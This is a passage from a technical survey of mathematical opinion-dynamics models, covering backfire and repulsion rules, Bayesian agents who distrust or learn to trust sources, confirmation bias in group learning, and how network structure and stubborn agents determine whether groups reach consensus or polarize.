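Chen and colleagues proved two general conditions for a connected network with mutual ties. If $\beta$ is below $1/M^2$, where $M$ is the strength of the strongest starting opinion on either side, no weight can be negative, so the agents only average and the network reaches consensus. If $\beta$ is above $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the strength of the weakest starting opinion, every pair of neighbours on opposite sides repels from the start. Even the most moderate agent becomes more extreme, and everyone ends at −1 or 1. The proof is in an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues (2019), *Opinion Dynamics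 with Backfire Effect and Biased Assimilation*.

The second condition requires agents on both sides, because if all opinions have the same sign, no weight is ever negative, however large $\beta$ is. *A Model of Polarization on Social Media Caused by Empathy and Repulsion* (2020) tested BEBA from such a start, and the opinions converged. BEBA agents can therefore become more extreme than their group only if they have opponents, whereas agents under Dandekar and colleagues' biased assimilation rule can do so even when all agents are on the same side.

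Equal gaps can also have opposite effects. Agents at 0.5 and −0.5 are 1.0 apart, and at $\beta=5$ they repel each other. Agents at 0 and 1 are also 1.0 apart, but they give each other a weight of 1 for any $\beta$ because one of them is neutral. This makes sense if the midpoint separates supporters from opponents, but less sense on a scale with no natural midpoint, such as how much to spend on schools, where moving the zero would change who repels whom.

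A moderate message can persuade an agent when an extreme one can't. Suppose an agent at −1 with $\beta=1$ has four neighbours who all hold the same opinion. If they are at 0.5, the agent moves all the way to 0. If they are at 1, it gives them no weight and stays at −1. For this reason, Chen and colleagues suggest that people who want to correct misinformation might do better by expressing moderate opinions. That advice depends on whether people respond as the formula assumes.

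A source that never changes its opinion can win over or repel a listener in the same way. If the source is at −0.5 and $\beta=4$, the dividing line is a starting opinion of 0.5. A listener who starts at 0.4 ends up agreeing with the source, while one who starts at 0.6 ends at 1. If $\beta$ is below 2, the source wins over every listener.

### Networks in the BEBA model

The two general conditions don't determine the outcome for a wide range of $\beta$. If opinion strengths in a network run from 0.1 to 0.9, consensus is certain for $\beta$ below about 1.2 and polarization is certain for $\beta$ above 100. Between those values, the outcome depends on the network and on where each opinion is located in it.

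Chen and colleagues explored this range on Zachary's Karate Club, a network of friendships in a university club. For each of 10,000 random sets of starting opinions, they searched for the lowest $\beta$ that produced polarization. That value was below 5 for most sets and never above 7, whereas the general condition requires a value around 10,000. The condition is therefore correct but nearly useless for predicting when a real network would split.

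The average starting opinion was a good predictor of the value on which the network agreed, and of the average opinion after a split. But similar starting averages could lead to quite different camps, depending on who held which opinion. Below the threshold, stronger entrenchment made the consensus less neutral in 79% of the sets.

They then compared three kinds of artificial network, each with 100 agents and about 300 ties. The first joined pairs at random. The second, a small-world network, started as a ring in which agents were tied only to their neighbours, and then a fifth of the ties were redirected at random. The third had a few hubs with many ties. The small-world network polarized at the lowest $\beta$ on average. The other two had similar, higher average thresholds, but the threshold varied most in the network with hubs, probably because the outcome depended so much on the hubs'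 opinions.

When Chen and colleagues redirected more of the small-world network's ties at random, the network split only at a higher $\beta$. This is probably because local ties let like-minded neighbours support one another against the rest, while random ties mix the two sides before their opinions harden. More contact between opponents therefore doesn't always make polarization more likely, even in a model where opponents can repel each other.

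Chen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for six sets of Twitter data, with starting opinions estimated by software from users' messages. The threshold was 2.9 for messages promoting the television series *Game of Thrones*, 4.9 for the 2016 US presidential election, 7.5 for the 2015 British election and 7.7 for the 2013 election in Delhi. For the two remaining sets, both about football, the paper's text gives 11.7 for whether Barcelona would win the Spanish league and 3.3 for the 2015 Champions League final, but its table gives the reverse.

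These figures show only how entrenched the users would have to be for the model to split them. Chen and colleagues read them as a sign of how easily each topic polarizes, but nobody measured the users' actual entrenchment, so a topic with a low threshold might still have ended in agreement.

### Repulsion at every distance

A harsher rule has no zone of attraction. Alvim and colleagues used the response $-x^3$ as an example of backfire in their 2024 model. An agent moves away from every view that differs from its own, but only slightly when the gap is small. Before weighting, a gap of 0.2 produces a move of 0.008, and a gap of 0.8 produces one of 0.51.

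If two agents are influenced only by each other, a gap of $d$ between them grows to $d+2d^3$ in one step. If they start 0.2 apart and equally far from the midpoint, the gap takes five steps to reach 0.35 and only three more to reach 1. A gap of 0.02 would take more than 600 steps to reach 1, and the agents would seem to agree for most of that time.

One agent who reacts in this way can lead a group to consensus instead of splitting it. Alvim and colleagues give an example in which six agents hold beliefs about the statement "vaccines are unsafe". Three start between 0.8 and 1, and three between 0 and 0.2. The agent at 0 has the strongest influence on the agent at 1, who reacts with cubic repulsion, so that agent's belief never falls. Another agent follows the one at 1 fanatically, and the rest respond in other ways. All six eventually agree that vaccines are unsafe.

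The agent at 1 acts here much like a source component with a single member. The others' influence only holds it in place, while its own opinion still pulls theirs toward 1. In another run of the same example, with backfire elsewhere in the network, the group didn't reach consensus. The outcome therefore depends on which agents backfire and whom they influence, as well as on whether backfire occurs.

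### Opinions on many topics at once

People rarely hear an opinion on one topic in isolation, and may reject a view on taxes because of the speaker's views on immigration. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, studied a model in which each agent has a list of opinions, one per topic, written as a vector $u_i$ of length 1. The fixed length can represent a limited budget of attention, since an agent with a strong opinion on one topic must have weaker ones on others. When agent $j$ influences agent $i$, the new opinion is

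$$u_i+\alpha\,\langle u_i,u_j\rangle\,u_j,$$

rescaled to length 1. The angle brackets stand for the scalar product, which multiplies the two agents' opinions topic by topic and adds up the results. It is positive if the agents agree overall and negative if they disagree overall, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of influence.

Suppose A's opinions on two topics are (1, 0), B's are (−0.6, 0.8), and $\alpha=0.5$. The scalar product is −0.6, so A moves away from B to about (0.98, −0.20). A had no opinion on the second topic and now leans against it only because B favours it. Repeated meetings like this could link opinions on unrelated topics.

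Alidou and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the agents all end up holding either one list of opinions or its exact opposite. The only exceptions are populations that divide into two groups where the opinions of every member of one have a scalar product of exactly zero with those of every member of the other. Such groups never influence each other.

Earlier work had proved this for two topics. With three or more, the difficulty is groups that are nearly unrelated. Agents within each group already nearly agree or nearly oppose each other, and agents in different groups hardly affect each other, so every meeting changes very little. No fixed number of meetings is enough to escape from every such state. The proof shows that chance eventually brings two groups into noticeable contact, after which they can merge. There are never more groups than topics, so this can happen only a limited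 number of times.

The theorem counts full agreement as polarization, because all agents are then at one of the two points. But two camps are likely if the starting opinions are random and each list of opinions is as probable as its opposite. Reversing one agent's starting opinions changes nothing except that this agent's opinions stay reversed throughout the process. Each agent is therefore equally likely to end on either side, and a large population divides roughly in half. Alidou and colleagues leave open how long this takes, how large the camps are when attraction is stronger than repulsion, and what happens when agents can influence only some of the others.

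### How much depends on the ends of the scale

When repulsion grows with distance, opinions keep moving apart unless the model sets a limit. In the first example, the gap that began at 0.6 reached 0.97 after three steps. Without a limit, it would continue to 1.42, 2.74 and 8.86. Jager and Amblard's printed rules contain no limit, but their simulated groups stop at the extreme positions, so the program presumably had one.

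Axelrod and colleagues limit the opinion scale to prevent such unbounded movement, and because surveys usually offer a limited range of answers. *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) describes another model in which values below 0 or above 1 are set to the nearer of the two. That model uses repulsion to explain extreme opinions. Repulsion explains why the agents move apart, but they stop at the limits the modeller chose.

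The limit can even create the camps. With $c=0.5$, the group of eight ended as four agents at 0 and four at 1. Without the limit, the three outer agents on each side move ahead of the inner one. After four steps, the three lowest agents are at −0.27 and the fourth is at 0.31. This gap of 0.58 is more than $c$, so members of the same camp begin to repel each other. With the limit, the three outer agents stay at 0 until the fourth arrives. The response function separates the two sides, but in this example the similarity within each side comes from the limit.

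Clipping opinions to the scale also hides a fault in BEBA's formula. For the pair at 0.5 and −0.5, any $\beta$ above about 5.3 gives a value beyond the scale after one step. At $\beta=8$ the denominator is zero, and at $\beta=10$ the formula would move the first agent to −2.5, past its opponent. Chen and colleagues consider such reversals outside the model's valid range, so they added the special rule. They also suggest investigating a version whose opinions stay within the scale without clipping.

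Modellers have several alternatives to a hard limit:

- **Slower movement near the ends.** Cornacchia and colleagues' agents move a fraction of their remaining distance, so they approach 0 and 1 without crossing them. Starnini and colleagues mention a psychological basis for this kind of slowing, the "polarity effect", by which people with more extreme opinions are less prone to change them. If repulsion continues, though, the camps still end at the extremes.
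- **Repulsion that stops at a distance.** In *Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities* (2023), some ties always repel, but only while the two agents are within a confidence bound. Final opinions can spread far beyond their starting range, yet they remain finite because distant agents stop influencing each other.
- **A fixed total strength of opinion.** The agents of Alidou and colleagues can't leave the scale because the model rescales their opinions after every meeting. But for the same reason they can't be indifferent to everything. With a single topic, every agent would already be at −1 or 1. The theorem therefore shows how opinions line up along one division, and doesn't show moderates becoming extremists.

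Limits on the range of opinions in a model may matter less when other influences keep most opinions away from the extremes. *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks* (2023) fitted a model to data and compared versions with and without these limits. The overall pattern was similar, but without limits a thin tail of opinions extended beyond the range of the data.

The meaning of the scale matters too. If a belief is a probability, 0 and 1 are real limits, because nobody can be more than certain. A survey answer of "strongly agree" is only the most extreme option the questionnaire offers, and two people who choose it may still differ greatly in how strongly they agree.

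Even on an opinion scale with limits, agents end up at the extremes only if no other force restrains them. Axelrod and colleagues found that a weak attraction to each agent's own starting position, which economic self-interest might produce, can be enough to prevent polarization.

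## Distrust and confirmation bias among agents who gather evidence

In most of the models so far, agents hear only one another's opinions, and no opinion is truer than any other. Many real disputes are about facts that people can check, such as whether a drug works. Agents who test such claims and share their results usually end up agreeing, though sometimes on the wrong answer. But they can split permanently if they stop listening to evidence from those who disagree with them.

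### The two-option problem

Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) used it to represent a community of scientists. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two options, such as an established treatment and a new one, and shares the results. In the simplest version, everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$ or $0.5-\varepsilon$, and the agents don't know which. B is in fact better, and an agent's belief is the probability it assigns to B being better.

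In each round, agents whose belief is 0.5 or higher try B a fixed number of times, $n$. The others use A, which teaches nobody anything because its success rate is already known. All agents then apply Bayes' rule to the results they see. If B succeeds $k$ times in $n$ trials, an agent multiplies its odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, seven successes in ten trials multiply the odds that B is better by about 5, which raises a belief of 0.6 to 0.88. Four successes lower the same belief to 0.4, and the agent switches to A. Although B is better, about one in six sets of ten trials will produce four or fewer successes.

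If everyone sees and trusts all the results, the group ends in consensus. Either all agents become nearly certain that B is better, or their credences that it is better all fall below 0.5 and they stop testing it. This second, mistaken consensus is permanent because nobody collects more evidence about B. Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, since an unlucky run then misleads fewer of them, but it takes longer to agree.

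### Distrusting the evidence of those who disagree

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) changed how agents treat each other's results. Their motivating example was the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors disagree about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's evidence.

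Suppose that one agent reports evidence $E$ to another. The listener isn't sure that the report is true, and gives it a probability of $q$. If $H$ is the claim that B is better, the listener's new belief is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=q\,P(H\mid E)+(1-q)\,P(H\mid\text{not }E).$$

This is Jeffrey's rule, an extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. The listener averages the beliefs it would hold if the evidence were real and if it were not. O'Connor and Weatherall let $q$ fall as the gap $d$ between the two agents' beliefs grows:

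$$q=1-d\,m\,\bigl(1-P(E)\bigr).$$

Here $P(E)$ is the probability the listener would have given the evidence before hearing the report, and $m$ sets the strength of distrust. Putting the second formula into the first gives a simpler one:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P(H)+(1-d\,m)\,\bigl(P(H\mid E)-P(H)\bigr).$$

The listener therefore moves a fraction $1-dm$ of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule would give if the listener fully trusted the report. When $m=1$, this fraction is one minus the gap, the same factor that Alvim and colleagues use to discount distant opinions.

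When the gap reaches $1/m$, the report has no effect. O'Connor and Weatherall tried two rules for larger gaps. Under one, the listener ignores the evidence. Under the other, the evidence shifts the listener's belief in the opposite direction, much as a distant opinion does under the backfire rule. This shift is limited because $q$ can't fall below zero, the value at which the listener is certain that the report is false.

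In their example, one agent starts at 0.6 and another at 0.3, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $m=2$. The first agent tests B ten times and sees seven successes. It rises to 0.88, while the second rises only to 0.45. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.43, although both agents moved in the right direction. If the first agent sees seven successes in another ten tests, the second just passes 0.5 and begins to test B itself.

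The first report raises the belief of a listener who starts at 0.2 only to 0.27. The tester's belief is now 0.61 away, beyond the limit of 0.5, so the listener distrusts the tester. If the listener ignores distrusted evidence, it stays at 0.27 however many successes the tester reports. If it counts distrusted evidence in reverse, a second report of seven successes lowers its belief to 0.23. The drop is small because seven successes was not a very probable result to begin with, so the listener learns little from deciding that it didn't happen.

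### How often communities split

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents in which every agent saw all the others' results. They varied the success rate of B from 0.501 to 0.8, the number of trials per round from 1 to 100, and $m$ from 0 to 3, with 1,000 runs for each combination. When agents ignored distrusted evidence, 40% of all runs ended in agreement on the better option, 10% in agreement on the worse one, and 50% in a permanent split.

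They caution that these shares depend on which parameter values they included. They also counted a community as polarized if even one agent held out, so some of these cases involve lasting disagreement but not two large camps. The agents who accept B all end with beliefs above 0.99, while the holdouts' beliefs vary but stay at 0.5 or below.

No permanent split occurs at $m=1$ or below, because agents never completely ignore one another. A permanent split becomes possible at $m=1.1$, since an agent at 0.04 ignores one at 0.99. Even at $m=1$, communities with distrust took two to three times as long to agree, on average, as communities without it. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried other formulas for how trust declines. Splits were permanent only if evidence lost all its positive influence at some distance, though a very small remaining influence could delay agreement so long that the split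 was permanent in practice. Bounded confidence likewise removes all influence beyond some distance, whereas discounting only reduces it.

Stronger distrust (higher $m$) also left more agents with the false belief, because those who began as sceptics were less likely to listen to anyone who had tested B. Larger communities split slightly more often. Communities split less often when B was clearly superior, but some still did when distrust was strong.

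When agents counted distrusted evidence in reverse instead of ignoring it, communities split slightly more often and the sceptics' credences ended below 0.01. More agents usually held the false belief as well. Some of them could have learned from moderate colleagues, but the most convinced agents pushed them away faster than the moderates drew them in. In a few cases, mostly in small communities, reversing the evidence led to slightly more accurate average beliefs than ignoring it.

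These splits last partly because the sceptics never test B. They trust their own results completely, so if they tried B from time to time, they would almost certainly come to favour it eventually, even while ignoring evidence they distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall mention a similar result from Hegselmann and Krause (2006), who studied a version of bounded confidence in which the truth also attracts opinions. All agents in that version find the truth if each is even slightly attracted to it. O'Connor and Weatherall's model is therefore a better fit for people who reject a treatment and never use it than for doctors on both sides who treat patients and follow the outcomes.

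The simulated agents have no good reason to distrust each other, because they all report their results honestly. In 1954, by contrast, tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which selectively shared misleading results. Holman and Bruner simulated a community with a biased agent of this kind. The other agents did better when they could give less weight to a source whose results didn't fit their beliefs, although the biased agent still influenced some of them.

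O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group of researchers might review the Lyme evidence, since each side may trust people whose views are closer to its own. In their model, with $m=2$, the sceptic at 0.27 would listen to anyone below 0.77. But a neutral group that tests B will also become convinced that B works, so it has to persuade the sceptics before its own belief moves out of their range.

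*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends this kind of distrust to agents who investigate several questions at once. An agent's trust in another depends on how much they disagree across all the questions. Factions then form whose members agree on several questions, even if the questions are unrelated.

### Agents who learn whom to trust

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents distrust one another according to a fixed rule. In Laputa, a simulation program by the philosophers Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, agents instead use Bayes' rule to judge both a claim and the sources that assert or deny it. These sources are other agents and the agent's own inquiries. For each source, an agent has a probability distribution over the source's reliability, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right).

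If the average of that distribution is $r$, an assertion multiplies the agent's odds by $r/(1-r)$, and a denial divides them by the same amount. When $r$ is below 0.5, the agent moves away from what the message claims, like the earlier listener who suspected a source of inverting the truth. Each message also raises $r$ if it fits what the agent already believes and lowers $r$ if it is surprising.

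Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, describes two people, John and Mary, who hear the same source repeatedly assert a true claim. Mary gives the claim a probability of 0.75 and John gives it 0.25. Both begin with trust in the source of $r=0.5$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first message changes neither belief, because $r/(1-r)$ is 1. But it agrees with Mary's view and not with John's, so her trust rises to 0.51 and his falls to 0.49. The second message then raises her belief to 0.757 and lowers his to 0.243.

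If Mary's trust starts at 0.54 and John's at 0.46, they move apart from the first message. After 20 steps, Mary is almost certain the claim is true and John is almost certain it is false, although the source has told the truth every time.

Groups can agree or split, depending on whether their trust is well placed. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, Olsson (2013) simulated 1,000 groups whose members leaned slightly toward a claim, trusted one another and made no inquiries of their own. After ten rounds, nearly everyone was almost certain of the claim. Olsson calls this polarization because psychologists use the word for a group becoming more extreme, even if its members don't divide into camps, as they didn't here.

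Agents tended to divide when they distrusted sincere people, or trusted people who argued for the opposite of what they themselves believed. When agents distrusted people who really were misleading them, they agreed. The program pooled final beliefs from all the groups, so many agents could appear at each end even if every group had agreed internally, some at one end and some at the other. Olsson therefore also looked at individual groups on screen to confirm that they had divided.

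Distrust can separate two sincere people who start on the same side. In another of Olsson's examples, both lean toward the claim but have an average trust of only 0.38 in each other. Each hears the other argue for the claim, takes this as evidence against it, and becomes less confident. One person's confidence drops far enough that they start arguing against the claim, and the other takes that as evidence for it. From then on, each pushes the other further away, and they end up certain of opposite conclusions.

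Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, tested how common such results are. They simulated groups of 50 agents over 30 steps and averaged the results over 20,000 runs. The agents' own inquiries gave the right answer about 60% of the time. The researchers combined five distributions of starting beliefs with different levels of trust in oneself and in others, which gave 285 kinds of group. Polarization, measured by the spread of beliefs, increased in all of them and reached the maximum in most. Even groups that began undecided typically ended with about half their members certain of one answer and half certain of the other.

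### The dispute over their rationality

Olsson takes these results as evidence that polarization can be rational. Pallavicini and colleagues disagree, and they first ruled out several simpler explanations. Groups still polarized when trust stayed fixed, only more slowly. They also polarized when agents could not repeat a message without making a new inquiry in between. (These checks used fewer simulations than the main study.)

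Pallavicini and colleagues attribute the polarization to the agents' neglect of higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well they themselves reason. Someone who disagrees with many equally careful people should consider that the mistake may be their own. A Laputa agent lowers its trust in the others but not in its own inquiries. Pallavicini and colleagues conclude that applying Bayes' rule in this way is only part of being rational, but they do not specify or test a better rule.

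Olsson replied that groups also split in simulations where nobody makes any inquiries. Trust in one's own inquiries has no effect there, so a failure to lower it can't be the cause of the split. This answers the specific proposal well, but it doesn't exclude a rule under which widespread disagreement makes an agent less confident in the claim itself.

According to Olsson, the agents diverge because they judge sources by what they already believe and accept that a source may be systematically wrong. As with the earlier distrustful listener, John's belief could not have fallen if he had ruled out that possibility. Olsson holds that Bayesian rationality requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, so John needs no particular reason to suspect the source. Singer and colleagues' objection to unjustified priors applies here too.

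The agents also count some evidence twice, as averaging agents do, because they treat messages from different sources as independent. Olsson (2013) accepts that this assumption becomes false as the sources influence one another, but defends it as a useful simplification and a realistic description of how people treat their sources. Requiring a fresh inquiry before each message stops agents from merely repeating themselves, but their messages still partly reflect what they have heard from others.

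Olsson also argues that a group can polarize while its beliefs improve, as measured by the average probability its members give to the truth. If Mary starts at 0.75 and John at 0.1, the average rises from 0.425 to 0.5 as Mary moves to 1 and John to 0. Mary gains more than John loses because John was already close to zero. The same change makes the pair slightly less accurate by average squared error, which rises from about 0.44 to 0.5. Polarization and average belief in the truth also both rose in a typical larger simulation, but this doesn't show that the polarization helped.

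### When confirmation bias helps a group

Agents in Laputa and in O'Connor and Weatherall's model react to who sends the evidence, while those in Gabriel and O'Connor's *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (2026) react to what the evidence shows. Gabriel and O'Connor's agents choose between two options without knowing the success rate of either. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 and option A with probability 0.499. In each round, every agent tries the option it prefers 1,000 times and shares the results with the whole group. The two rates are so close that, by chance, 1,000 trials of B give fewer successes than 1,000 trials of A nearly half the time.

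An agent always accepts its own results. When it receives someone else's, it calculates the probability $\lambda$ that it would have given to exactly that number of successes, and accepts the results with probability

$$p_{\text{accept}}=\lambda^t.$$

The parameter $t$ is the strength of the bias, and at $t=0$ the agent accepts everything. If $\lambda=0.1$, it accepts the results with probability 0.56 at $t=0.25$, 0.32 at $t=0.5$ and 0.18 at $t=0.75$. An agent that rejects a report doesn't update on it.

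Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of group size and bias, with $t$ from 0 to 0.75. Groups with more bias were more likely to agree on the better option, B. An unbiased group fails when an unlucky run of results persuades everyone to abandon B. Biased agents who prefer B often reject those results, so they keep testing it longer. The evidence they accumulate usually persuades the agents who prefer A eventually.

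The formula also reduces communication in general, because agents reject most results, even those they expect. Each of the 1,001 possible outcomes of 1,000 trials is improbable. Even an agent with vast evidence that an option succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of only 0.025. At $t=0.5$, it accepts that report about 16% of the time, and a report of 468 successes about 6% of the time. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reduced communication, which Zollman had found useful among agents with no bias.

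Gabriel and O'Connor, citing work by Smaldino and colleagues, note that groups can also keep several options under investigation by communicating less or by searching in different ways. A group that can deliberately divide up the work may not need confirmation bias to preserve this diversity. The bias also helps little on easy problems, where unbiased groups already tend to find the better option.

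Biased groups reached consensus more slowly. Gabriel and O'Connor ran unbiased groups for 10,000 rounds, by which point all had agreed. At $t=0.75$, up to 5% of biased groups still hadn't agreed after 30,000 rounds. A group that needs a reasonable decision soon may do better with less bias, even if that lowers its chance of finding the best option.

More seriously, the benefit depends on agents never rejecting evidence completely. Under the formula, they might accept even a very surprising report, so the group eventually agrees. In an earlier study, Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a stronger bias, under which agents always reject sufficiently unlikely results. Some agents who preferred A then ignored the data that could have changed their minds, and groups could split permanently.

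In a talk at LSE, Zollman presented a model in which a community of biased scientists did better than a comparable unbiased one. But small changes in social structure could turn the biased community's performance from excellent to abysmal.

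## Who influences whom and when disagreement lasts

Social structure can also decide the outcome among agents who gather no evidence and only exchange opinions. Agents who discount distant views, like those who average, reach consensus on a strongly connected graph unless every agent starts at either 0 or 1. When their disagreement lasts, it is therefore usually because some agents influence others without being influenced in return, even indirectly, or because the group is split into separate pieces. Hostile ties can divide a group even when everyone influences everyone.

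### Six agents and a vaccine

Alvim and colleagues give an example with six agents, A to F, who disagree about whether vaccines are safe. A, B and C start at 0, 0.07 and 0.13, and D, E and F start at 0.8, 0.87 and 0.93. All six follow the discounting rule, and only the arrows between them differ from run to run.

In the first run, influence goes one way. F strongly influences A, while B and C, whose views are much closer to A's, have no direct influence on it. A's belief rises from 0 to between 0.6 and 0.8 by about step 8, and for a while A is the most pro-vaccine of the six agents. After about 20 steps, all six are "fairly against", between 0.2 and 0.4, and the binned polarization score is zero, although their beliefs may still differ.

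In the second run, influence is equally strong in both directions. A now hears B and C as well as F, and discounting gives B and C more weight because their views are closer to A's, so A never comes to favour vaccines. The score reaches zero after only about 8 steps, and the group ends up less opposed to vaccines than before.

The third run uses the graph from the first, but with two arrows reversed, so it has as many arrows as the graph that led to agreement. B now influences A, and E influences C, rather than the other way around. Nobody else influenced B or E, so their opinions now stay at 0.07 and 0.87 forever. Polarization falls considerably as the others move, but it never disappears. If the other four all settled in the middle bin, for example, the score would fall from 132 to 54.

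### Balanced influence

Alvim and colleagues also proved that polarization can last under the discounting rule only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Influence is not balanced.
- The graph is in separate pieces, with no arrow in either direction between them.
- Every agent starts at 0 or 1.
- All beliefs converge to a border between two bins.

The last condition is a side effect of the measure, and the second-to-last fails if even one agent has an intermediate belief. The remaining conditions are balance and separate pieces.

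Influence is balanced if each agent's total influence on others equals their total influence on it. If $I_{ij}$ is the influence of agent $i$ on agent $j$, this means that for every $i$

$$\sum_j I_{ij}=\sum_j I_{ji}.$$

The idea of balanced influence comes from the study of flow in networks, where as much water must leave each junction as enters it. Mutual influence of equal strength is always balanced, but one-way influence can be too. For example, if A influences B, B influences C and C influences A, all with strength 0.5, each exerts as much influence as it receives.

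Balance applies to groups as well as individuals. Adding up the balance equation over a group's members cancels their influence on one another, so the group influences outsiders as much as they influence it. A source component that influenced any outsiders would violate this, because outsiders have no influence on it. A balanced graph in one piece must therefore be strongly connected, so the consensus theorem for discounting applies.

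Imbalance doesn't prevent consensus, however. In one simulation with 1,000 agents, two media companies influence the public with strengths 0.8 and 0.4, while all other influences are 0.1. The stronger company exerts about eight times as much influence as it receives, yet the group agrees. The companies still respond slightly to their audience, for example by checking ratings, so the graph is strongly connected.

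Imbalance can still affect which belief the group agrees on. If these agents averaged beliefs, the stronger company's starting belief would count about eight times as much as an ordinary agent's, but still less than 1% of the total. Almost no real network is exactly balanced, so knowing that a network is unbalanced is almost no help in predicting whether it will polarize.

### When the source components agree

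Alvim and colleagues proved a more useful condition for consensus in 2024. They again assume continuous response functions under which agents always move part of the way toward a different view. The entire group then converges to a belief $v$ if and only if every source component converges to $v$.

As in averaging models, the agents within each source component reach agreement because nobody outside the component influences them. If all the source components settle on the same belief, no influence holds the other agents at a different one.

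In the vaccine example with the two reversed arrows, B and E are the only source components. If both had started at 0.87, all six agents would have ended there. Adding an arrow from A to E would also produce agreement, because E would then hear A, who hears B, leaving B as the only source component. B listens to nobody and started at 0.07, so all six would end there, almost certain that vaccines are unsafe.

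If the source components disagree, the theorem doesn't determine how far apart the agents end up or whether they form two camps. Those outcomes also depend on the response function. In *Ideological polarization in static networks*, Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 agents on a fixed random network, with an average of ten neighbours each. In their model, neighbours on the same side push each other further out instead of averaging their opinions, while opinions without support fade toward zero. For example, if the strength of influence is 3, two agents who hear only each other and both start at 1 push each other to almost 3.

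Agents in this model also give more weight to neighbours with similar opinions. When this preference is strong enough, opposed camps can last on a network where averaging would lead to consensus. Members of each camp reinforce one another's opinions and give little weight to neighbours in the other camp.

### Separate groups and fixed influencers

Alvim and colleagues also simulated 1,000 agents in two groups with no contact between them. Within each group, everyone influences everyone else with strength 0.5. If beliefs start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with the lower half in one group and the upper half in the other, the groups settle at 0.25 and 0.75. The binned Esteban-Ray score rises from 24 to 66, although the variance falls from 0.083 to 0.063. Agents that average beliefs without confirmation bias settle at the same values, so this split doesn't depend on the bias.

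The split depends on who is in which group. If the same 1,000 agents joined the two groups at random, both groups would settle near 0.5 and agree without any contact. Isolation only preserves a difference that already exists between groups. Even an influence of 0.1 between the groups eventually brings them together.

In another simulation, two agents influence everyone else with strength 0.6 and are influenced by nobody. Alvim and colleagues compare them to totalitarian media companies pushing an agenda. The remaining 998 agents influence one another with strength 0.1. If the two influencers hold beliefs of 0 and 1 and the others start evenly spaced between them, all the others settle at 0.5. The disagreement lasts, but there is very little polarization (the Esteban-Ray score is below 1) because only one agent is at each extreme.

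Averaging and discounting both lead to 0.5 here, but for different reasons. Under averaging, the influencers alone determine where the other agents end up, which is halfway between 0 and 1 regardless of where those agents start. In the earlier simulation, the stronger company had more influence on each agent (0.8 rather than 0.6), but less than 1% of the weight in the outcome because others also influenced it.

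Under discounting, the two influencers cancel each other out. The influencer at 0 pulls an agent at $x$ down in proportion to $x(1-x)$, and the one at 1 pulls it up by the same amount. The 998 agents therefore settle at their own starting average, which is 0.5 here but could have been 0.3 or any other value. The pulls cancel exactly only when the influencers are at the ends of the scale. With the upper one at 0.99, the others would drift very slowly to 0.495, halfway between the two.

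### Stubborn agents

An agent may also hear other views without giving up its own. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen modelled this by letting agents return partly to their starting beliefs at every step:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0).$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are those of the averaging rule, and $\lambda_i$ is agent $i$'s susceptibility to influence. At $\lambda_i=1$ the agent averages, and at $\lambda_i=0$ it is fully stubborn and never changes its opinion. *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (2024) points out that a fully stubborn agent is equivalent to one that hears nobody, since neither changes its opinion. The two media companies that influence everyone and hear nobody are therefore equivalent to fully stubborn agents.

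Partial stubbornness is enough to prevent consensus, even on a strongly connected graph. Suppose two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8, divide their weight equally between themselves and each other, and both have a susceptibility of 0.8. Averaging alone would bring them to 0.5 in one step, but their stubbornness leaves them at 0.44 and 0.56.

*Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) explains that the rule is equivalent to averaging on a larger graph, where each stubborn agent has an imaginary companion who always holds the agent's starting belief. Each companion is a source component. If two stubborn agents start with different beliefs, their companions never agree, so the whole group can't agree either.

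A single stubborn agent has the opposite effect. In the group of three from the averaging model, B starts at 0.9 and all three agree at about 0.47. If B's susceptibility falls to 0.9 while the others remain fully susceptible, all three end at B's starting opinion of 0.9, because B's companion is now the only source component. If all three have a susceptibility of 0.9, they end at 0.45, 0.51 and 0.43. Slight stubbornness therefore has a much larger effect when only one agent has it than when everyone does.

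*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) shows that in a strongly connected graph with stubborn agents, each agent's opinion always converges to a weighted average of the starting opinions. Stubbornness can therefore preserve two camps but can't turn moderates into extremists.

The starting belief in the formula can stand for other lasting influences on the agent. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) mentions outside factors that affected the group in the past and still do. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the fixed belief can also differ from the agent's initial opinion, for instance if it comes from the media.

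*Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* also reports that experiments have supported the model in small and medium-sized groups, and that the evidence suggests groups usually fail to agree because people are stubborn, rather than because they lack contact. A new source of information may therefore change the mind of someone who has heard only one side, but not of someone who has heard the other side and rejected it. In the vaccine example, an arrow from A to E reduces disagreement only if E is willing to change opinion.

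### Hostile ties fixed in advance

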